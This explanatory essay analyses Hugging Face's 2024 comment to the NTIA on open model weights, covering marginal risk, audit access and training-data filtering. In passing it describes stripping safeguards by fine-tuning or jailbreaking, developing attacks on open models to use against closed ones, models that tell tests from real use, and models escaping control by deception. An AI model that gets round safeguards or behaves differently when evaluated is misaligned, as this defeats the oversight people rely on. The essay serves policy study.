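# Hugging Face's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open model weights

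## The US government's question about open model weights

In March 2024 Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing AI models, sent the US government a 20-page comment on whether the public should be able to download the weights of powerful AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was gathering comments for a report to the president that could recommend restrictions. Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* mattered because few organisations knew as much about open release or had as much at stake in it.

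### What changes when a developer releases the weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are a very long series of numbers. During training, an algorithm works through large amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as its developer intends. When the NTIA (2024) opened the consultation, it explained that a person who has the finished weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

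Many developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and offer access only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a user's software send queries to the model and receive its responses. Such a model is called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

According to the *Background* chapter of the NTIA's eventual report, releasing a model's weights has three main consequences. One is that anyone can customise the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original data. Other techniques need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of these usually take far less skill,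 money and computing power than training a new model. They require equally little of someone who wants to remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy. Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning them through an API, but the NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

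After releasing the weights, the developer also cannot withdraw access to the model, moderate its use or see what people do with it. A site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can share them in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or bank can therefore use it without sending confidential data to the developer, but the developer cannot watch for misuse. However, very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some chance of working.

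### Between closed and open

Developers can release AI systems to different degrees. Irene Solaiman (2023) sorted five years of published systems into six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper funded by her employer, Hugging Face.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
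| Staged | Wider access in steps, with time between them to study harms | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use of the model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

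Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, but the developer has less control over the risks. Towards the top, a few rich companies decide what the technology does and who may examine it. Solaiman treated the choice as a trade-off between avoiding concentrated power and limiting harm, and did not name a best level.

Unlike the other release methods, staged release is more a timetable than a level of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. The model ended up downloadable. Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

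Two further terms apply across the levels. Under gated access, people get the model only if someone approves their request or they accept set terms. A developer that hosts a gated model can revoke a user's permission. It loses that control when users download the model, because an approved user can send the files to someone else. Solaiman therefore called gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloads, though still a barrier worth having. Structured access means controlled use with different permissions for different people. For example, vetted researchers might receive the weights while everyone else uses an API.

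Solaiman also found that developers had grown more guarded since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers set in training, in effect the weights) tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She suggested this was because stronger models call for more care and because large companies are the ones able to build such models and keep them closed. By early 2024 the pattern was more mixed. In its request for comment, the NTIA pointed to large, publicly available models from Google, Meta, Mistral and others, and it cited Solaiman's paper for the idea that openness comes in gradients.

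### The executive order

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 described "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" from models with widely available weights. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. Biden wanted views on the danger that people would fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both.

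The task fell to the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband and radio spectrum.

Its mandate covered what the order called dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a powerful general model that people can fine-tune for many purposes. To count as dual-use under section 3(k), it had to meet several conditions:

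- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

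The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control by deception.

The order stated that technical safeguards do not take a model out of this category, so a model that refuses dangerous requests still qualifies if someone could easily modify it to comply. This test suits open weights because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards. The size condition was vaguer. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition. The report ultimately recommended monitoring and no immediate restrictions.

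A separate provision, section 4.2, required developers to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. The reports had to cover training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order did not forbid anyone to publish weights, and it left the NTIA to consider whether the government should ever do so. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

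### What the NTIA asked

The NTIA announced its request for comment on 21 February 2024, and the Federal Register (2024) published it on 26 February. The request contained nine numbered questions and 39 lettered sub-questions, and comments were due by 27 March. The NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments.

The NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether the number of recipients, say 10,000 or a million, could determine the latter. It asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and whether that delay was likely to change. It also asked about the risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models, and the role of other components such as training data. Its technical questions included whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation and what an auditor would need to see. A further question covered licences, competition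 and the analogy with open-source software.

Question 7, on governance, was the longest. In one part, the NTIA named Hugging Face and GitHub as examples of hosting services and asked what role such services should play in making dual-use open-weight models more or less available, whether they should host models that don't meet certain safety standards, and who should set those standards.

Question 8 asked about rules that would last, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. A threshold of this kind is attractive because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The NTIA asked whether it would remain a useful guide to risk in the long term, particularly for open weights. The request itself gave a reason for doubt, noting that fine-tuning needs less and less computing power. A regulator can learn little from the original training count about what somebody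 later does to the released model with little computing power.

In question 2, the NTIA asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and information resources. Much of the argument that followed was about this comparison. The risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already pose is usually called marginal risk. If a downloaded model gives someone the same lock-picking instructions that a search engine would have found in a minute, the marginal risk is close to zero. If the model guides a novice through something that neither a search engine nor a closed model would have helped with, the marginal risk may be large.

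The NTIA's report defined marginal risk more strictly. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater than the risks from comparable closed models, non-AI technology and models outside the dual-use definition, and additional to the risks from open-weight models already in circulation. The last condition reflects the fact that nobody can un-release weights, so restrictions work best on future models. Benefits had to pass the same tests. The agency also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another, a point that marginal comparisons can easily obscure. It conceded that marginal risk is hard to assess in practice because researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results are only limited help in predicting what the next release will add.

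### Hugging Face's stake in the answer

In its comment, Hugging Face described itself as a "community-oriented company" based in the United States and France. Its platform hosts models and datasets, and the company does research and publishes courses and tools. In a later government filing, Hugging Face (2025) named Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta among the organisations whose work it hosts, alongside startups and universities. It also described its Transformers and Diffusers software libraries as the standard framework for implementing and sharing advanced models.

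A limit on publishing weights would therefore have restricted Hugging Face's own business, and a safety standard for hosts would have required it to vet what it hosts. The comment opens by describing the company's work but does not discuss how restrictions would hurt its business. The NTIA had also borrowed some of its own framing from a Hugging Face paper. These ties don't make the company's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for outside evidence, especially on matters the company is best placed to observe, such as how well its own moderation works. The comment has 156 footnotes, so a reader can check much of it, although a number of them cite Hugging Face's own posts and policies.

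The NTIA had told commenters that they did not need to answer every question. Hugging Face skipped question 6, on legal and business issues, and the part of question 3 on how open weights might support US national security or affect human rights. The second omission is more noticeable because the consultation grew out of security worries.

The filing gives the company's name and Brooklyn address but names no author. The only clue to who wrote it is the version history of *policy-docs*, the company's online repository for its submissions to governments. Solaiman, whom Hugging Face lists elsewhere as its Head of Global Policy, uploaded the document there on 4 April 2024 and updated the PDF on 9 April. She may well have helped write it, but the history shows only who posted the file.

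## What Hugging Face argued

Hugging Face began by broadening the NTIA's question beyond model weights. It argued that the availability of a model's weights is, by itself, a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, and that outsiders cannot properly check AI developers' claims without open models to work on. Most of its recommendations follow from these two positions.

### Openness and availability

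Hugging Face recommended judging a foundation model's openness by at least three components: its datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. Flaws in the data, such as social biases, usually reappear in the model, so the weights alone leave much of its behavior unexplained. The weights still mattered a great deal because training had become so expensive that most researchers could study a large model only if someone else published one.

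The company also distinguished the scale of access, which is the number of people who can use a model, from its breadth, which is how varied those people are and especially whether they include people with no ties to the developer. An independent organisation could provide breadth by gating access and approving researchers with specific, well-motivated projects, so a model might be broadly available even if only a few hundred people could use it.

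A closed model can reach millions of people through an API, which requires little more than an internet connection, whereas downloaded weights are useless to anyone without the computers and skill to run them. Hugging Face concluded that a hosted model can do more harm in total than an open one because so many more people use it. The company did not propose a specific number of recipients as the cut-off for wide availability.

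Hugging Face also doubted that restrictions would keep capabilities scarce. It wrote that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. Its example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API before Meta's OPT and the BigScience research project's BLOOM appeared with downloadable weights in 2022. The NTIA had asked how long open models take to catch up, but Hugging Face gave no estimate. It said only that timelines vary, and that responsible open projects need longer because they deal with legal and ethical problems before release.

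### Why evaluators want the weights

Hugging Face's most developed argument, which takes up more than a page of the comment, is about evaluation. Hugging Face first pointed out that some tests are impossible without the model itself. To measure how much electricity a model uses, for example, a researcher has to run it on hardware whose power consumption they can record.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured the energy use of 88 models in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), which the comment cites. Two of the three worked at Hugging Face. They ran the models on the same type of rented machine, in batches of 1,000 queries repeated ten times. Classifying text took an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 queries, while generating images took 2.9, over a thousand times as much. Specialised models were also far more efficient than general-purpose ones at some tasks. On one set of science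 questions, the most efficient specialised models emitted 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries, against about 10 grams for general-purpose models. Nobody outside the companies could make the same measurements for commercial products such as ChatGPT, because an API doesn't report the energy used and the companies did not publish the figures.

Another of the comment's examples is that language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and reproduce them word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. They found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Earlier researchers had queried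 GPT-2 without starting from its training passages and found only 600 memorised examples, or about 0.00000015% of the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text, to rule out good guessing. GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model trained on the passages. In a sample that deliberately overrepresented repeated passages, the six-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. An API provider that limits prompt length would therefore make memorised text harder for attackers to extract, but also harder for auditors to find.

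This example supports Hugging Face's broad definition of openness better than it supports open weights alone. GPT-2's weights were also public, but the later study revealed much more because its researchers had access to the training data. An auditor with that data and an API that allowed long prompts and fixed settings could run much the same test. Measuring energy use is a clearer reason to need the model itself, although a developer could let an auditor meter its servers.

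Hugging Face also argued that researchers need the weights because designing a new test usually takes many trial runs on variations of a system, which are cheaper and easier to control on their own machines. Hugging Face had developed tests of bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial systems.

The company also argued that developers have different priorities from the public and may understate a model's faults without meaning to. They can choose a metric that favors their model, overlook test questions that leaked into the training data, or report scores for a version other than the one in the product. Hugging Face pointed to calls for a "safe harbor" to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

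Outside researchers can't reliably study a model through an API, because the provider can change the model at any time or edit users' prompts before the model receives them. Small differences in how someone runs a common benchmark can also change the score. If a score drops from one month to the next, researchers may be unable to tell whether the model, the processing around it, or only the test has changed.

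Hugging Face concluded that a robust evaluation system needs open-weight models that are "substantially similar" to commercial ones. This is persuasive for developing tests, but someone still has to run the finished test on the commercial model, which brings back all the problems with APIs. Much of the argument also supports access for evaluators, which is narrower than letting anyone download the weights. Having an independent organisation decide who gets access would address a good part of it.

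Hugging Face discussed a more secure arrangement, in which researchers work with the full model inside an isolated virtual machine, but objected that this takes a lot of computing power and staff time. The better reason for public release is probably independence, since a developer that chooses who examines its model can exclude the researchers it fears.

### The claim of a thousandfold return

Hugging Face listed many benefits beyond evaluation. Businesses that use open-weight models can keep control of their data, which Hugging Face expected to become the next source of monopoly power. Security researchers can use open models to discover attacks that also work on closed ones. Hugging Face pointed to open-source software for the economic benefit, and wrote that money put into open technology "pays off over 1000x" elsewhere in the economy.

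The source is *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated a "supply-side value" of $4.15 billion and a "demand-side value" of $8.8 trillion. The second number is about 2,100 times the first, so the arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is not a return on investment.

According to The Decoder's *Study*, a news article on the paper, the $4.15 billion is the cost of rewriting all the widely used open-source packages once. The $8.8 trillion is the cost if every company that uses them had to write its own. The Stack, another technology news site, explained that the researchers counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard model to convert them into hours of work. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it.

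Suppose package *i* costs *cᵢ* to write and *nᵢ* companies use it. The supply-side value is the sum of *cᵢ*, and the demand-side value is the sum of *cᵢnᵢ*. Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of companies using a package, weighted by cost. So the figure of 2,100 mostly reflects how many companies share the same code. It does not mean that a dollar spent on open technology produces a thousand dollars elsewhere.

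The $8.8 trillion also depends on the unlikely assumption that, without free software, each company would write its own replacement. Most would buy a product that someone else had written once. Whitacre (2024) made this objection in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, and noted that a market-price estimate in the working paper's appendix comes to only $177 million. That figure is also hard to accept, because it is less than the estimated cost of writing the software.

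The smaller number, $4.15 billion, also has problems. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) lists maintenance and non-technical work among the things that the line-counting approach ignores, so the figure understates what people have put into open-source software. The study behind the estimates also left out operating systems, which would have raised them. Neither estimate measures model weights. Companies may well save a lot by not repeatedly training the same kind of model, but Hugging Face had no comparable figure for those savings.

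### When open weights are riskier than an API

Hugging Face argued that the risks of open-weight models are mostly similar to those of other software and depend just as much on context. It made an exception for models built specifically to cause harm, which it compared to malware. It ranked non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made with AI, as the most serious and pressing risk, based partly on severity and partly on the difference that openness makes. It also pointed out that the most worrying models are far too small to count as dual-use foundation models, so a rule for very large models would miss them, and that people with moderate resources could train them from scratch.

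Hugging Face thought open weights added little risk for several other threats. Governments that wanted AI for an attack would probably build their own. Propagandists might find human writers cheaper. In voice cloning, hosted services could do as much harm as open models, and the company cited the fake audio of President Biden that had led the voice company ElevenLabs to ban a user.

It then tried to state when open weights make things worse. Any model can add to risk if it opens a new route of attack, makes attacks cheaper, and gives attackers something they could not build for themselves. For an open-weight model to be riskier than one behind an API, Hugging Face set three further conditions:

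- the misuse requires fine-tuning that the API does not allow;
- software can easily identify the malicious content as malicious;
- the safeguards withstand basic evasion, such as jailbreaking.

The condition about fine-tuning concerns what an attacker gains by downloading the weights. The attacker gains nothing extra if the hosted model will already do what they want, or if the provider will let them fine-tune it to do so.

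Open weights are more dangerous relative to a hosted model when misuse is easy to detect and the safeguards hold. A provider's main advantage is that it can watch for misuse and block it, and people lose that protection when the model runs on a private machine. Monitoring helps little if the provider cannot tell whether a program that encrypts every file on a computer is ransomware or an ordinary security tool. A filter also helps little if it recognises malicious requests but lets them through when someone rewords them.

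Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can meet all three conditions. For example, someone might want to fine-tune an image generator on photographs of a classmate. A hosted service can forbid this, scan the model's output for nudity, and block common workarounds. Someone who has downloaded the model faces none of these obstacles. This fits Hugging Face's view that openness makes a particular difference to NCII.

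As a general test, though, the conditions are too strict. A filter that stops half of all attempts still prevents harm, and a provider with account records can ban a user it failed to stop the first time. Fine-tuning is not always necessary either. If the only obstacle is a filter on the provider's servers, an attacker can run the downloaded model without it. The test could also become less favorable to open weights over time, because the last condition will hold more often as closed developers get better at resisting jailbreaks.

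Hugging Face did not apply these conditions to some of the most serious dangers in the executive order. It discussed malware several times, but mentioned biosecurity only as a field where openness and security can both benefit, and nuclear devices mainly as a subject developers might keep out of training data. It made no argument about models escaping human control.

### Data selection and platform moderation

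Hugging Face's preferred remedy was safety by design, which means reducing the danger while building the model. For example, the developers of StarCoder 2, a model that writes code, removed known malware from its training data to make it harder to fine-tune for misuse. The company wrote that training a finished model to refuse harmful requests adds some friction but is not very robust. It also suggested limiting access to collections of harmful material, since anyone fine-tuning a model for abuse needs examples.

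For models already in circulation, the comment relied heavily on moderation by platforms, citing GPT-4chan as one example. In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher revealed that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and extremism. Bots running the model had posted more than 30,000 messages on the board. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

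On the model's discussion page, KCramer asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. A doctor and safety researcher called for a registration system like those that control access to medical data. Kilcher asked in reply for a concrete harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not also cause, which is essentially the marginal-risk argument. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that after "a lot of internal debate" the company had left the model up because researchers could learn from it. The company had required clear warnings and disabled the tool for trying the model in a browser.

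The criticism continued, so the company rushed out a gating feature and soon disabled access to the model. By then people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Several had put copies elsewhere, and one user posted links to a mirror in the same discussion. Hugging Face's comment cited the case as an example of limiting a harmful model's use, and did not mention the copies. It claimed only that removing such models "can help limit their spread". That is fair, since the removal eliminated the easiest source, even though anyone determined to find the model still could.

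Gorwa and Veale (2023) found in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face had launched its hosting service without public terms of service or a content policy. An August 2022 policy set guidelines for users' comments but no clear principles for models. The June 2023 revision covered both and restricted, among many other things, malicious code and sexual content created without the consent of the people shown. Staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face described consent as a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023).

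When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face staff can make it less visible, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. By the time of the 2024 comment, the company also required documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. That rule helps people use popular models sensibly, but a harmful model can do damage well before it reaches that threshold, and GPT-4chan never came close to 10,000 downloads on the site.

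When the NTIA asked about safety standards for hosts, Hugging Face described its own practices but took no position. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), AI Forensics later found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site readily produced fake nudes, which casts doubt on how well those practices work.

### The rules it proposed

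Hugging Face favored openness but accepted that models trained on malware, hate speech or personal data might need different release conditions, and that existing controls on information should apply in high-risk settings. It objected to making open weights themselves the target of regulation. It wrote that policy should "target use cases", with guidelines for all models regardless of how people access them.

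Hugging Face opposed any threshold based on a single variable, including the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. It argued that training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and that developers will adapt to whatever number the government picks. It wanted obligations to depend on how and where people use a model, with research treated differently from commercial products.

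Hugging Face recommended starting with voluntary reporting, a softer approach than the executive order's compulsory reporting. Developers would disclose which externally replicable evaluations they had run, instead of the results of red-teaming. The company expected this to build regulators' expertise.

Hugging Face took a firmer position on commercial products, calling for "robust transparency requirements" for all of them. It also wanted additional scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that use large amounts of cloud computing because of their size or number of users. These rules would have placed the greatest burden on companies selling access to hosted models. That suited Hugging Face, whose business was built on sharing open models, but the rules also followed from the argument that harm grows with use.

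Hugging Face's comment leaves out some practical detail. For example, Hugging Face mentioned licences that forbid certain uses as a way to limit misuse, but didn't discuss who would enforce those licences because it skipped the NTIA's legal and business questions.

Hugging Face proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set metrics and standards, and asked the government to fund the agency well. It admired the EU AI Office's ability to decide case by case which models pose a systemic risk. The company wrote that evaluations should eventually help determine how people may use a model, but that they were not yet mature enough. Their immaturity is a good reason to distrust a rigid threshold. It is also a reason for caution about publishing the weights of a very capable model, because a developer that discovers a danger afterwards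 cannot take them back.

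## Where other commenters disagreed and what the evidence shows

Many of the critics who wrote to the NTIA accepted that open weights had benefits, but they worried more about what anyone could do after a developer published a model that turned out to be dangerous.

### The case for holding some weights back

In its own comment, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

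This argument serves OpenAI's commercial interest, since it sells access to hosted models. OpenAI also didn't say in its comment how much the groups had gained from the models or whether they switched to another one. Still, in this example, a provider disrupted attackers whose requests may have looked like any other programmer's, a possibility that Hugging Face's test left out.

OpenAI wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and APIs, and it did not ask for a ban. It wanted developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to test them for catastrophic risks before any kind of release. For an open release, it wanted the tests to cover the ways an attacker might fine-tune the model. It would exempt cheaper models, because testing could consume much of their budget and they seemed unlikely to be that dangerous.

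If a model proved dangerous, OpenAI would want its developer to warn people and delay wide release while they prepared. For example, operators of critical infrastructure might get early access to strengthen their defences, and companies that make DNA to order might screen requests more carefully. This is close to staged release, with the time between stages spent on defence.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more concerned about rival states. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), he argued that publishing weights could undermine US controls on exporting advanced chips. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models, but a company that can download a finished model doesn't need to train it. He also worried that a government with a private collection of software exploits could fine-tune an open model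 to be better at hacking than any version its developer had tested.

Withers rejected a simple comparison between open weights and open-source software. Publishing a program's code helps people find and fix its flaws, but much of the danger from a powerful model comes from deliberate misuse. Humans also can't read weights, so outsiders can't repair a model by inspecting them line by line. Still, he thought one attractive strategy was to encourage the spread of American models at or slightly above the level of Chinese ones, while discouraging the spread of the most advanced American models. That would work only while the United States stayed ahead.

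Other critics focused on future models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk. It added, however, that nobody could reliably predict a model's capabilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) went further and recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

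Hugging Face's allies included Meta, the code-hosting company GitHub and a group of Stanford scholars. Meta wanted the government to focus on responsible deployment of all models. Stanford HAI urged policymakers to assess marginal risk in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024).

The two camps agreed more than this suggests. Meta wrote that not every model should be open, and that it might be right to give some highly advanced models to researchers first. It had limited access to its own Audiobox model partly because of concerns about voice impersonation. Meta also warned against relying too much on secrecy, since closed weights can leak or be stolen. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how much evidence of danger should justify delaying a release, and who should have to produce it.

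### Do auditors need public weights?

Hugging Face cited *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) three times to support its argument that outsiders need more than an API. The paper compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model.

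White-box access helps partly because auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can also reveal dangerous abilities that a model's safety training has hidden.

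Internal access can even provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Asking the chatbot questions can turn up examples of flattery, but finding none proves little. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't.

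All this supports Hugging Face's complaint about APIs, but it does not show that the public needs the weights. Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model. They also matched each auditing technique to the access it requires, in a comparison to which Hugging Face had referred the NTIA. This arrangement allowed every white-box technique they listed except copying the weights.

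They suggested several ways to provide such access. Auditors could develop tests on a mock version of a model, and the developer could then run them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

Some of this had not yet been built, and Casper and colleagues called designing a secure, flexible and comprehensive API an open research problem. Certain combinations of internal data might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes over what to share. Developers also have strong incentives to limit access when no law requires it. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside audits of leading closed models had involved little more than black-box access.

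Hugging Face's point about independence applies only to models with open weights. Auditors can examine those models without the developer's permission, but they need a legal right of access to audit a closed commercial model, however many open models exist.

Some audits may not need internal access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it shows how a system would behave in practice. For instance, it makes sense to test a finished hiring tool to find out whether it rejects older applicants. Casper and colleagues would add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

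The case for public weights is stronger for research than for auditing. As Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), companies regularly retire closed models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. A downloaded model stays the same. Some research also needs the training data, though, and auditors may need a developer's documentation and internal test results.

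### How much risk do open weights add?

Kapoor and colleagues also tried to make arguments about marginal risk more precise. They proposed that anyone assessing a threat should:

- say what the threat is and who would carry it out;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily defences could adapt;
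- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of dangers such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies typically lacked a comparison. For example, a researcher might show that an open model could give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen without checking whether the same information was already online.

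The 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, which all had an interest in the answer. They were careful, though, to say that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, only that it could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk. Such a study also could not show that open models were safe, which matters if a government has to decide before the evidence is available.

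They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. A closed provider would also struggle to tell an attacker's search from a legitimate one, which is essentially Hugging Face's condition about recognising malicious content.

They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone could now fine-tune an open model on images of a particular person and share it with people who had no editing skills. This had already harmed people.

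The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in AI would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. The rating was a judgement about early 2024, and those assumptions should be checked again before it is applied to much stronger models.

The evidence on biological weapons is also dated. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies, including one by OpenAI, in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. OpenAI told the NTIA that GPT-4 posed "no significant marginal risk" in this area. By 2025 developers were much less sure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several of their warnings. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly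 help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

These were cautious decisions by companies about their own products, not measurements of how much an attacker would gain. But they do change the comparison with open weights. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model rated high risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and acknowledged that someone who holds the weights can often remove such safeguards. A model might therefore be acceptable to offer through an API but not to release with open weights.

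Hugging Face's own marginal-risk test leads to the same conclusion. If 100 people ask a hosted model for help with a serious crime and its safeguards stop 20 of them, an equally capable open model that all 100 can run would help up to 20 more people. If the provider then improves its safeguards until they stop 90, the same open model would help up to 90 more, so its marginal risk is four and a half times as large even though its capabilities have not changed.

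Marginal risk is a poor way to decide whether the total danger is acceptable, because open weights look better when they are compared with a careless provider's API.

Researchers still lack much of the evidence they need to make the comparison. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still do not systematically measure them against closed models and existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made on release day can go out of date as people fine-tune the model. Advanced models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result before release may be misleading. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for any open model that would surpass the best closed ones, which is sensible because no closed model would already offer the same capability.

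### Can developers build safety into the weights?

People can remove most existing safeguards from an open model by fine-tuning it. Hugging Face had suggested that developers instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in 2025.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for some models, and for others removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This strict filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, they used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less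 than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to clean up the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

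The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, while attackers could usually defeat earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. One alternative method, which disrupts a finished model's handling of harmful material, failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. That is a serious weakness in an open model, because honest users often fine-tune models too.

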